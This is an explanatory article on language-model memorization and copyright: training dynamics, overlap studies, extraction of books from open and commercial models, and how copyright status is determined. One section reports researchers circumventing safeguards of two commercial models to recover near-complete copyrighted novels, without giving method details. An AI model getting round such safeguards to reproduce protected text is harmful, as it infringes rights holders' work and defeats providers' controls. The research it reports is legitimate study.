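# Copied text in language-model output: copyright risks, and how to check and label a draft before publication

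## How published text gets into a model's answer, and what copyright protects

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies train these programs on very large collections of books, news articles, web pages and other writing, much of it under copyright. Most of what a model produces is a new sequence of words, but an answer occasionally reproduces a published sentence, paragraph or longer passage without quotation marks or the author's name. Anyone who puts such an answer into an article or book may unknowingly publish another person's work.

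The matter is already in the courts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Most of the suits attack the use of copyrighted works in training, but a growing number concern the text that comes out. (Mark Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of these cases; A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist.)

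### How a model writes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a number. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless.

During training, the model processes example texts token by token. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a line from *Pride and Prejudice*: "There are few people in England, I suppose". After "There are few", the adjustment makes "people" more probable. If the training data also includes a Lemony Snicket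 novel in which "There are few" is followed by "sights", training on that sentence makes "sights" more probable. After many such adjustments, the weights capture general patterns of the language, and the model can continue sentences that appear nowhere in its training data.

To produce an answer, the system feeds the user's request (the prompt) into the function, which returns a probability for each possible next token. The system uses a selection rule to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The simplest rule always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Many systems instead pick at random from the more probable tokens. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "Harry" may therefore lead to "Potter" in one answer and "Truman" in the next.

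A model's weights encode some very specific text as well as general regularities, even though the model doesn't look up stored documents when it generates an answer. For example, the linguist Noam Chomsky invented the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of grammatical nonsense. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test in which Meta's Llama 3 model, given "Colorless", assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and then assigned each remaining word a probability of more than 90%. General regularities of English would not produce those probabilities, so the weights hold that sentence. Storing a particular training text in a form from which the model can reproduce it is called memorization.

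Coincidence is a poor explanation when 50 tokens in a row of a model's output match a published book. The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that even if every token in a 50-token passage had a probability of 90%, the model would write the whole passage word for word only about once in 200 attempts (0.9 to the power 50 is roughly 0.5%). They count a passage as memorized if the model would complete it exactly at least once in 1,000 attempts. As a control, they ran the same test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotes, no passage in it reached a probability of even a ten-trillionth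 of one percent.

Researchers often deliberately get a model to output memorized text to measure it, and they call this extraction. Reproduction is a broader term for any appearance of published text in an answer, whether or not anyone asked for it.

### Three routes into an answer

A language model can reproduce text that it has memorized and stored in its weights. In the most extreme case so far, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the opening text "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It needed some help at the chapter breaks, where it tended to stop. The researchers ran the model on its own, but most people use commercial products that add other software. This may include an output filter that blocks or changes an answer before the user sees it, so a model can have memorized passages that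 its users never see.

Many systems can also retrieve documents while preparing an answer, so a model can reproduce text that isn't stored in its weights. The U.S. Copyright Office describes how the assistant Claude, when asked which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, can write several search queries, send them to a search engine and receive the full text of the top results. The system adds that text to the prompt, and the model continues from the longer prompt. An answer can therefore draw on an article published that morning and repeat its exact sentences.

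Users also supply published text themselves when they paste in a report to summarize or a chapter to translate. Providers advertise their models for both jobs. A summary may keep whole sentences from its source, and a translation reproduces the entire work in another language, which the law reserves to the copyright owner.

For someone checking the draft, the routes differ mainly in how easy it is to trace the source. A user who pasted in a document has the source at hand. A system that fetched a page had its address and may display it. Memorized text comes with no reference to its source. One answer can draw on all three routes, and it is rarely possible to tell from the finished paragraph which sentence came by which.

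### Why models memorize some texts and not others

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by training models from scratch. They inserted passages from books, Wikipedia articles and other texts into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number for each text at random. Without random assignment, they couldn't have told whether a model memorized a sentence because it was frequent or because it was simple. More copies led to stronger memorization, but the same number of copies had less effect in a collection of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the data.

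Memorization also depended on when the model saw the texts. The finished model had not memorized them when Wei and colleagues put them only into the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they were only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Later training evidently gradually erases what earlier training stored. Hedderich (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, finds a mechanism for this in Pythia, a family of open research models. The weight changes that store a repeated text conflict with the changes that other texts cause, so the model loses the text unless it keeps appearing in the training data.

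Models do not reproduce most of their training texts word for word. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test in which the developers of a multilingual model gave it the first half of each of 965 documents from the final part of its training data. The model rarely reproduced the rest, even though models are most likely to memorize text they see late in training. The passages it did repeat verbatim were boilerplate, such as page headers, from English and French web text that still contained duplicates.

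Outside the laboratory, text is repeated mostly because people quote it and copy it across the web. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their comparison had all memorized the same two passages in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotes. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose training data included no whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could still complete a few passages, including lines the book quotes from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Leaving a book out of the training data therefore does not exclude the parts of it that are widely repeated elsewhere.

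A book's popularity seems to have little effect on how much of it a model memorizes if the number of copies in the training data stays the same. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books into training data equally often, their smaller model memorized both to a similar degree, and their larger one memorized the popular books only slightly more. Both models are small compared with commercial ones, so popularity could have a stronger effect in larger models.

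Model size is the other well-supported cause of memorization. The Hubble model with 8 billion weights memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, lists many studies that agree, but it also lists the reason for the effect as an open question. Size alone does not determine how much of a particular book a model memorizes. Cooper and colleagues found that models of similar size from different companies had memorized very different amounts of the same book.

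The evidence on distinctive wording is weaker. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on English text that accidentally included a few foreign sequences. Of the twenty sequences the model memorized most strongly, seventeen contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and it could reproduce one string of Japanese words when given the first token. This suggests that models more readily memorize text with rare words. But *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that, at moderate levels of repetition, larger models are less likely to memorize structurally complex sequences, while small models show the reverse. The two results can both be right, because rare vocabulary and complex structure are different properties. Still, an unusual phrase in a draft is a poor guide to whether the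 model copied it.

Much about what models memorize remains unexplained. Llama's training data included both *Harry Potter* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. When Lemley and Cooper gave the model the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different monologue in a similar voice, but it named the book's hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The weights had stored a fact about the novel, but this test did not show that they had stored its text.

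### What copyright protects

Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning the particular wording and arrangement an author chose, but not the facts or ideas in it. TRIPS, an international trade agreement, extends protection to "expressions and not to ideas, procedures, methods of operation" (quoted in Huang and Liu, 2026, *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*). Stanford University's *Copyright Basics FAQ* explains that copyright may protect a particular novel about a romance in space, but anyone can use the theme. Names, titles and short phrases are also free to use. An answer that reports an article's findings in new words therefore normally copies nothing protected, but one that repeats the article's paragraphs probably does.

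Copyright protection begins automatically when an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as a saved file. Registration is voluntary, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* American works have not needed a copyright notice since 1 March 1989, according to Purdue University's *Overview and FAQ*, so a missing © sign on a web page is little evidence that the text is unprotected. A work needs only modest creativity to qualify, so almost any paragraph of ordinary prose is protected, though an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers is not.

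A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work, and to perform or display it in public. The University of California counts translations as adaptations. European law also includes the right to communicate a work to the public, which covers putting it on a website. In the United States and the European Union, these rights usually last for the author's life plus 70 years. Everything published in the United States before 1 January 1931 is now in the public domain, so anyone may use it.

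Even while copyright lasts, the law permits some uses without the owner's consent. Many countries allow quotation, commonly on condition that the person quoting names the source. The United States has fair use, an open-ended exception in which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Britain and Canada have fair dealing, which permits a use only if it is fair and serves a purpose listed in the statute, such as criticism, review or news reporting. The EU has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, which matters to companies that train models. It covers the copying needed for the analysis, but not publishing the copied passages afterwards.

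Copyright infringement is the legal wrong of using protected expression in a way the law reserves to the copyright owner, without permission and outside any exception. Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, and is punished mainly by universities, newspapers and publishers. Many countries also give authors a legal right to have their name on their work, so failing to credit them can also break the law. A website that posts the whole of a new short story without permission infringes copyright even if it names the author and links to the magazine, though crediting the author means it isn't plagiarism. A columnist who publishes a page of *Pride and Prejudice* under their own name is plagiarizing, but there is no copyright infringement because Austen's novel is in the public domain.

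A passage that a model reproduces can be both plagiarism and copyright infringement, because it comes without the author's name and without permission. Adding the name fixes the plagiarism but doesn't replace permission, though it may help a short passage qualify for a quotation exception.

Four parties have a stake in a copied passage. The rights holder owns the copyright and is often the author, but may be a press or newspaper that acquired it. The provider is the company that trains the model or offers it as a service, such as OpenAI or Google. The writer prompts the model and uses its answer in a draft, and the publisher makes the finished text public. A blogger who posts an answer unedited is both writer and publisher, and a newspaper can be the publisher of one copied passage and the rights holder of another.

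## How often models repeat published text

How often a language model repeats published text depends on what the user asks for and on how many words in a row count as a repeat. Almost every answer, like almost everything people write, contains short strings that someone has published before. Long copied passages are rare in ordinary use, but researchers who tried to extract famous books from language models have sometimes recovered nearly the whole text.

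### Ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (November 2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues tested how much published text models reproduce when users aren't trying to extract it. They wrote or collected 3,696 harmless prompts for 15 tasks, including short stories, travel blog posts, film reviews, recommendation letters, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. They gave these to versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

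Providers rarely disclose what they train on, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of public web text, collected up to March 2022, instead of the actual training data. They marked every string of at least 50 characters in an answer that also appeared word for word in the web text, and allowed for words taken from the prompt. The overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters in these strings. For example, a 3,000-character answer with two 150-character matches has an overlap rate of 10%.

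The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The true rate of repeated training text is probably higher, because the models were also trained on newer web pages and on sources that are not on the public web.

The task affected overlap at least as much as the model did. Texts that explain or inform had three to ten times the overlap of creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum contained no match. One likely reason is that there are fewer natural ways to state a fact than to invent a scene.

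The overlap rate counts stock phrases and distinctive text equally, so a rate of 15% does not mean that the model copied 15% of its text from somebody. Fifty characters are only eight or nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is exactly 50 characters long and could have been written independently by many people. Other matches were more distinctive, such as a fragment from GPT-4o about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages.

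Longer matches are better evidence of copying, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters (roughly 17 words), and about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, contained a match of at least 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words). Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Aerni and colleagues looked at the longest matches from individual models and found code in six of nine, although none of the prompts was explicitly a programming task. Very long matches in ordinary prose were therefore probably even rarer than one in 10,000. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text, often pieced together from several sources.

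Some of the repeated strings were quotations. The models put real statements from interviews into their articles, crediting some to the right source, some to the wrong one and some to no one.

To find out how much of the overlap came from memorization, Aerni and colleagues had models write news articles about real events from before and after the models' training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so the models had evidently memorized some of the coverage. But articles about the later events, which the training data could not have covered, still contained a good deal of overlap, so a large part of it comes from standard news phrases or older articles.

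The researchers also collected human-written stories and explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all written after the models' training data ended. They compared these with the models' answers to the same prompts, or reviews of the same films. The median overlap rate was zero for each of the three kinds of human text, while the models' medians reached 7.5%.

The human film reviews nevertheless had an average overlap rate of over 7%, because some of the reviewers had plagiarized. Aerni and colleagues traced the 135 reviews that overlapped with the web text by at least 80% and found that 101 contained word-for-word copies of older IMDb reviews and another 21 were copied from other websites. Human copying was thus concentrated in a small number of reviews that were mostly copied, whereas the models repeated short strings in a large share of their answers. An editor used to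 catching plagiarists may therefore look for the wrong pattern in a model's draft.

Prompts that researchers write may differ from what people ask in practice. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran the same search on about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found similar overlap rates. These conversations involved even older models, so the exact percentages describe only models up to 2024. Providers have since changed their training data and output filters, and either change could raise or lower the rate.

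### The probability of a passage

Counting matches in finished answers shows what a model happened to write. For rare events, the probability of a particular passage is more informative.

To calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage, researchers give it the words that come just before the passage in the original, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to each token that follows. They don't need to generate any text, so they can test a whole book quickly. But they need access to the probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide.

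Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change how often a model reproduces a whole passage. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model writes the passage in about 60% of attempts (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). At 0.9 per token, it does so in about 0.5% of attempts, or about 0.003% if the passage is 100 tokens long.

A passage with a low probability can still appear if people try often enough. If the probability is 0.5% per attempt, the passage appears at least once in about 40% of batches of 100 attempts. A writer who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but a provider whose users supply the same lead-in 10,000 times should expect to send it out about 50 times.

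All of these probabilities depend on the lead-in. A model that would complete a paragraph of a novel half the time when given the paragraph before it may never write any of it when asked for an article about gardening. The risk rises if the user pastes in part of a published text. It also rises once the model begins to write a memorized passage, because each correct token becomes part of the lead-in for the next.

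### Recovering books from open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 open-weight (downloadable) models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used to train models. The researchers picked half the books at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

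The researchers moved through each book in steps of 10 characters. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They then calculated the share of the book covered by continuations that met a given probability threshold, the lowest being one in 1,000 attempts.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, could complete only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3. But the same model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, so the average is a poor guide to any particular book.

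The measured share of a book also depends on how likely the model must be to complete a passage for that passage to count. About 96% of *Harry Potter* lay inside passages that Llama 3.1 70B would complete at least once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 91% at one in 100, 75% at one in 10, and 43% at one in two. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the share stayed below 0.4% at one in 100 and all higher probabilities.

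Models of similar size can differ widely in how much of a book they reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* when the threshold was one success in 1,000 attempts. The figure was about 4% for a model of similar size from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 6% for one from Alibaba. Newer Llama models had generally memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size, so reproduction doesn't necessarily become rarer with each new generation of models.

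Longer excerpts in the prompt led to more copying. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at a time, its completions covered about 12.5% of the book. With 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, they covered nearly 80%. A user who pastes in several pages of a published novel and asks the model to continue therefore runs a much greater risk of getting copied text than one who asks for a new story.

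The test gave the model real text from the book at every step, so these shares do not mean that a user could obtain the same proportion of a book by asking for it. A user would already need much of the book to repeat the test. Llama 3.1 70B wrote out *Harry Potter* from a few opening words, but that was an extreme case.

Exact matching also misses passages that any reader would recognize as copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five added, dropped or replaced tokens. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open research model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It could reproduce 1.42% of them exactly, and 2.57% when near-exact copies were included. The rate stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written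 after the model's training, so coincidental matches don't explain the higher figure.

For Llama 2 70B, the looser definition added 1,606 passages from F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* that the exact test had missed. The model could not have reproduced 1,289 of them word for word, because the test let it choose only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and at least one token of the original was not among them. The differences were typically in punctuation, such as a space after a dash, and sometimes in spelling or minor syntax. Even the higher counts are minimum estimates, since the method examines only the most probable variants.

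### Recovering books from commercial models

Results from open-weight models may not carry over to commercial products, which have additional safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, trying to recover thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They circumvented the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 but did not need to for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

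They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, and divided the number of matching words by the length of the book. This is a much stricter test than the 50 characters that Aerni and colleagues used. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run with each model gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Approximate cost | Safeguards circumvented |
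|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.40 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.20 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.40 | Yes |

Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book being tested, so the *Harry Potter* results were not typical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two that are in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers got no usable text of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, from any of the four models. The same was true of a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training, which the researchers included as a check.

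Even these modest results probably overstate what the same effort would recover from an arbitrary book, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. But a small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 was about 3,700.

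The table does not rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and generally reported the single run that recovered the most text. A low figure doesn't show that a model has memorized little. GPT-4.1 declined to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but further experiments with it recovered more text from the books.

Extracting an imperfect copy of a novel cost $120, while a shop copy costs a few dollars, so few people would use the method to avoid buying the book. The results matter because they show that commercial models had stored long stretches of copyrighted books and that safeguards did not reliably stop the models from reproducing them. The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025. Three months later, their method still worked on some of the systems.

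### How long a match must be

Researchers who study extraction usually treat a match as evidence of memorization only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. A 2026 dispute shows how much findings depend on that minimum.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after extra training in turning plot summaries into full prose. They took 81 books that were not part of this training, summarized each one passage by passage, and collected 100 answers to each summary. They counted a word in a book as reproduced if it was in a run of at least five words that also appeared in one of the answers. They excluded five-word runs that were already in the summary, because the prompt had supplied them.

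Cooper (2026) argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. Cooper is an author of the other book-extraction studies, which use longer minimums. In one of Cooper's invented examples, a character in a novel puts "two cups on the table". A model that writes a different kitchen scene may use the same five words without having been trained on the novel. Such coincidences are likely because 100 answers per passage add up to about 100 times as much text as the book, and a match in any one of them counts.

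The summaries can also produce matches. Suppose a summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh one night. A model could easily turn this into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains the same sentence, the measure counts eight words as memorized, although the model could have written them from the summary alone. Removing shared five-word runs doesn't help, because the summary and the sentence share no such run.

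The threshold strongly affects the result, as Liu and colleagues' figures show. In one set of experiments, they trained the models further on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on books by other authors. Average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and 11.7% lay in runs of 20 or more. Multiplying such shares by the average coverage suggests that about 6% of a typical book lay in runs of at least 20 words, and about 3% in runs of at least 50. A 37-word minimum would therefore have given a figure between about 3% and 6%, rather than 48.5%.

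For a few books, the stricter minimum makes much less difference. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and runs of at least 50 words accounted for 68.9% of the whole book. The longest single run in the study exceeded 460 words. Neither chance nor a plot summary can explain matches that long, and Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction. The disagreement is about the coverage figures and what they imply for books in general.

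Cooper also criticized the paper for not reporting how long the matches were and for not testing how many would arise without memorization. The paper now includes a breakdown by length and two tests for chance matches, apparently added in a later revision. Average coverage was 0.9% when Liu and colleagues compared books with unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared books with answers that the models had written for unrelated books. If five matching words are enough to count, chance alone can therefore account for about a tenth of a book, but not half of it.

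These tests do not settle the problem with the summaries, because the researchers never gave the models a summary of the book they scored the answers against. Cooper proposes a better test, running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, so that any coverage would have to come from chance or from the summaries. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against the summaries as an explanation, since passages whose summaries shared more words with the original did not yield noticeably longer matches. But they looked at the longest match for each passage, so this is weaker evidence about the many short matches.

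Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after extra training on computer-generated stories, but the longest run stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues interpret this result, which is low compared with training on real novels, as a sign that practice at the task is not enough to bring out memorized text. Cooper replies that 19.4% can't count as almost nothing here and as a fifth of a book memorized elsewhere. Cooper seems right. The five-word measure can triple without the model reproducing any longer passages, so it doesn't reliably measure how much of a book a model has memorized.

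The choice of measure also affects whether the output seems like a substitute for the book. The covered words are scattered over tens of thousands of answers and mixed with other text, so a reader would need the book to find them and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the answers from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that readers could use such output instead of buying the book.

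The study's most useful result for ordinary writers may be the one for GPT-4o before its extra training. Liu and colleagues gave the model detailed summaries of passages from all 81 books and asked it to write in each author's style. Average coverage was 7.4%, and no run was longer than 26 words. The model followed the plots closely but used its own words. The test was demanding, since few people ask for a specific scene from a specific novel in such detail.

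A 37-word minimum is a rule for deciding whether a model memorized a passage, not a safe length for copying. A shorter match may still be a distinctive sentence that belongs to someone else, and a longer one may be in the public domain, such as a passage from an old Bible translation.

### What a writer can conclude

A 1,000-word explanatory article written by a model has about 6,000 characters. At an overlap rate of 10%, about 600 of those characters would be in strings that already exist online. That could be a dozen separate strings of 50 characters, most of them everyday phrases. An overlap of this size is normal and is no reason to reject the article.

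Longer matches are less likely but deserve more attention. If the 2024 figures still hold, about one answer in 40 contains a match of 100 characters or more. A single article will probably not have one, but a website that publishes 40 articles, each taken from a single answer, has about a 64% chance of at least one, assuming the answers are independent. The rate is probably higher for factual articles than for fiction. The average doesn't show which article contains a match, so the publisher still has to search each one.

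The book experiments don't provide a similar estimate, because the researchers worked hard to obtain text that ordinary users rarely request. They are more useful for judging where the risk is greatest. A writer who asks for the best-known scenes of *1984*, or pastes in a chapter of a popular novel and asks for more, is much closer to the conditions of those experiments than one who asks for a report on a local planning dispute. Text that has been heavily copied is the main danger, and a model is less likely to reproduce a little-known author's work.

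That reassurance applies only to memorized text, because none of these studies measured how often answers repeat sentences from retrieved web pages or user-supplied documents. The studies also looked for identical or nearly identical wording, so a low overlap rate does not rule out a close paraphrase of someone else's article.

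## Why a model cannot know what is copyrighted

A language model that reproduces a living novelist's words usually can't tell whose they are or whether it may use them, while a careful author who quotes them knows the source and can ask for permission. Copyright status can't be determined from the words alone, training rarely preserves a record of where they came from, and any permission to use them is probably in someone's private files. Some models do treat famous copyrighted books differently from famous old ones, but tests suggest that this ability is limited.

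### Copyright status depends on a text's history

A paragraph from an out-of-copyright novel looks no different from a paragraph from a protected one. A novel's copyright status depends on who wrote it, when the author died, when and where it was first published, whether anyone renewed the copyright, and in which country someone wants to use it. *SHIELD* (2024), which describes a system that checks a work's status before a model answers, lists much the same factors.

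If the owner has issued a public licence, its terms matter too. For example, anyone may republish Wikipedia text, but the licence requires them to name Wikipedia as the source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that a model can breach this licence by reproducing an article without the credit. The black hole passage that Claude 3 Opus reproduced could therefore be lawful in an article that credits Wikipedia but breach the licence in one that doesn't.

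No register lists every protected work, because copyright begins automatically. The records that exist are hard to search. For American works, The Online Books Page's *Copyright Registration and Renewal Records* lists several partial sources, including scanned catalogues for 1891 to 1978 and a Stanford database that covers only renewals of books. Project Gutenberg, which distributes free e-books, sometimes needs to show that nobody renewed an old copyright. According to its *Copyright How-To*, it accepts this research only from volunteers who have shown they can do it.

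### An example: *The Old Man and the Sea*

Ernest Hemingway's novella *The Old Man and the Sea* first appeared in *Life* magazine on 1 September 1952, according to the catalogue of the Morgan Library & Museum. The list *2032 in public domain* gives the date of his death as 2 July 1961. Based on these facts, the novella's copyright has a different expiry date in each of Canada, the European Union and the United States.

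Copyright in Canada used to last until the end of the fiftieth year after the author's death, so Hemingway's works entered the public domain there on 1 January 2012, as Michael Geist's *Life Under Life Plus Fifty* (2012) reported. The current term in the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (2022) is life plus 70 years. Applying it to Hemingway would wrongly suggest that the novella is protected until the end of 2031. The longer term took effect on 30 December 2022, and the University of Alberta's *Extension to Copyright Term in Canada* (2022) explains that works already in the public domain stay there.

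The EU also uses life plus 70 years, and the calculation is correct there. The novella enters the public domain there on 1 January 2032.

In the United States, the life-plus-70 rule generally applies to works published after 1977. For a book from 1952, the term is 95 years from publication, but only if someone renewed the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that works copyrighted between 1950 and 1963 needed a renewal to get their second term. Renewals for 1952 were due in 1979 and 1980, according to The Online Books Page's *Copyright registrations for 1952*. Simon & Schuster's copyright notice for the novella lists a 1980 renewal by Mary Hemingway, the author's widow. The American copyright therefore lasts until the end of 2047. Without that renewal, it would have expired at the end of 1980.

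Knowing the author and the country is still not enough. Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms* came out in 1929 and entered the American public domain on 1 January 2025, as the Authors Guild's *Works by Faulkner, Hemingway, Woolf, and Steinbeck Enter the Public Domain* (2025) reports. Under Article 7 of the EU's Term Directive, an American work by an author from outside the EU generally loses protection there once its American copyright expires. The 1929 novel therefore became free in most of the EU on the same day, but an older treaty with the United States keeps it protected in Germany until the end of 2031. For the two books, copyright ends as follows:

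| Where someone uses the text | *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) | *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | End of 2011 | End of 2011 |
| European Union | End of 2031 | Generally end of 2024 (Germany: end of 2031) |
| United States | End of 2047 | End of 2024 |

Simon & Schuster shows an excerpt of the novella online with a copyright notice, while Faded Page, a Canadian site for public-domain books, lists the novella among its ten most downloaded titles of 2024. A model could learn the same sentences from either copy. If the model reproduced a chapter, a Canadian publisher could print it, but an American publisher would need permission.

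Statements on the web about what is in the public domain often leave out the country. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Canadians (and Anyone Else Outside the US)* describes a radio special that the Canadian broadcaster CBC ran to mark the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* entering the public domain in 2024. That was the American date, and the cartoon had been in the public domain in Canada since 2022, fifty years after the death of its last surviving co-author. A model trained on such coverage may learn one country's date and apply it to another.

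### Training separates a passage from its source

Millions of texts adjust the same weights during training, and normally no record links a stored sentence to its source. Developers also usually split long texts into pieces for training, so a page from a later chapter of a book can reach the model without the author's name or the copyright notice.

Quotation makes the source harder to establish, even if a developer keeps good records. If a line from a speech entered the training data through a book review that quotes it, a perfect record would list the review as the source, and someone would still have to work out who wrote the line.

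A model predicts the text of a copyright notice just as it predicts the rest of its output. Most notices share the same standard wording, so a model can complete one even in a novel it has never seen, as Cooper and colleagues found. A notice in a model's answer is therefore no evidence that the text above it belongs to the person named.

Generating text doesn't normally give a model information about whether that text is copyrighted. A long run of very probable tokens may indicate that the model has memorized a passage, but idioms and legal boilerplate produce similar runs, and the probabilities don't identify an owner. The model may have more information about retrieved or pasted documents, because the prompt may include their title, address or copyright notice.

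### Permission is often private

Suppose a newspaper licenses an essay to one magazine for one issue. The magazine may print the essay, but a website may not copy it. The terms are in a contract that the newspaper and magazine have no reason to publish, so a model can't learn them from public text. The model also rarely has reliable information about who will publish its answer, where, or in what form.

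Sometimes even a person who wants permission can't find out who could give it. The University of Alberta's *Happy New Year and Happy Public Domain Day* notes that the ownership of old, out-of-print books can be hard to trace because small publishers close or are bought by larger ones.

### Some models did separate protected books from free ones

*LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models can take copyright into account. The study asked seven chat models for long passages from 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books, most of them bestsellers. The public-domain books were by authors who had died before 1954, in line with the EU's life-plus-70 rule. The study used 1,147 prompts, repeated them up to 30 times, and counted only matches longer than 160 characters, allowing isolated one-word differences.

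GPT-4 reproduced an average of about 33,000 characters from each public-domain book and about 775 from each copyrighted one, a ratio of roughly 43 to 1. Llama 2 reproduced about 1,900 and 700 characters respectively, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. OpenGPT-X, a European model, reproduced almost nothing from either group, so its low figure for copyrighted books shows only that it generally cannot recite books, copyrighted or not.

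The difference between GPT-4's output for public-domain and copyrighted books may partly reflect its training data. Anyone can post a public-domain book online, so the models have probably seen more copies of such books. But GPT-4's refusals often cited copyright as the reason, so its developers had evidently also trained it to treat the two groups differently.

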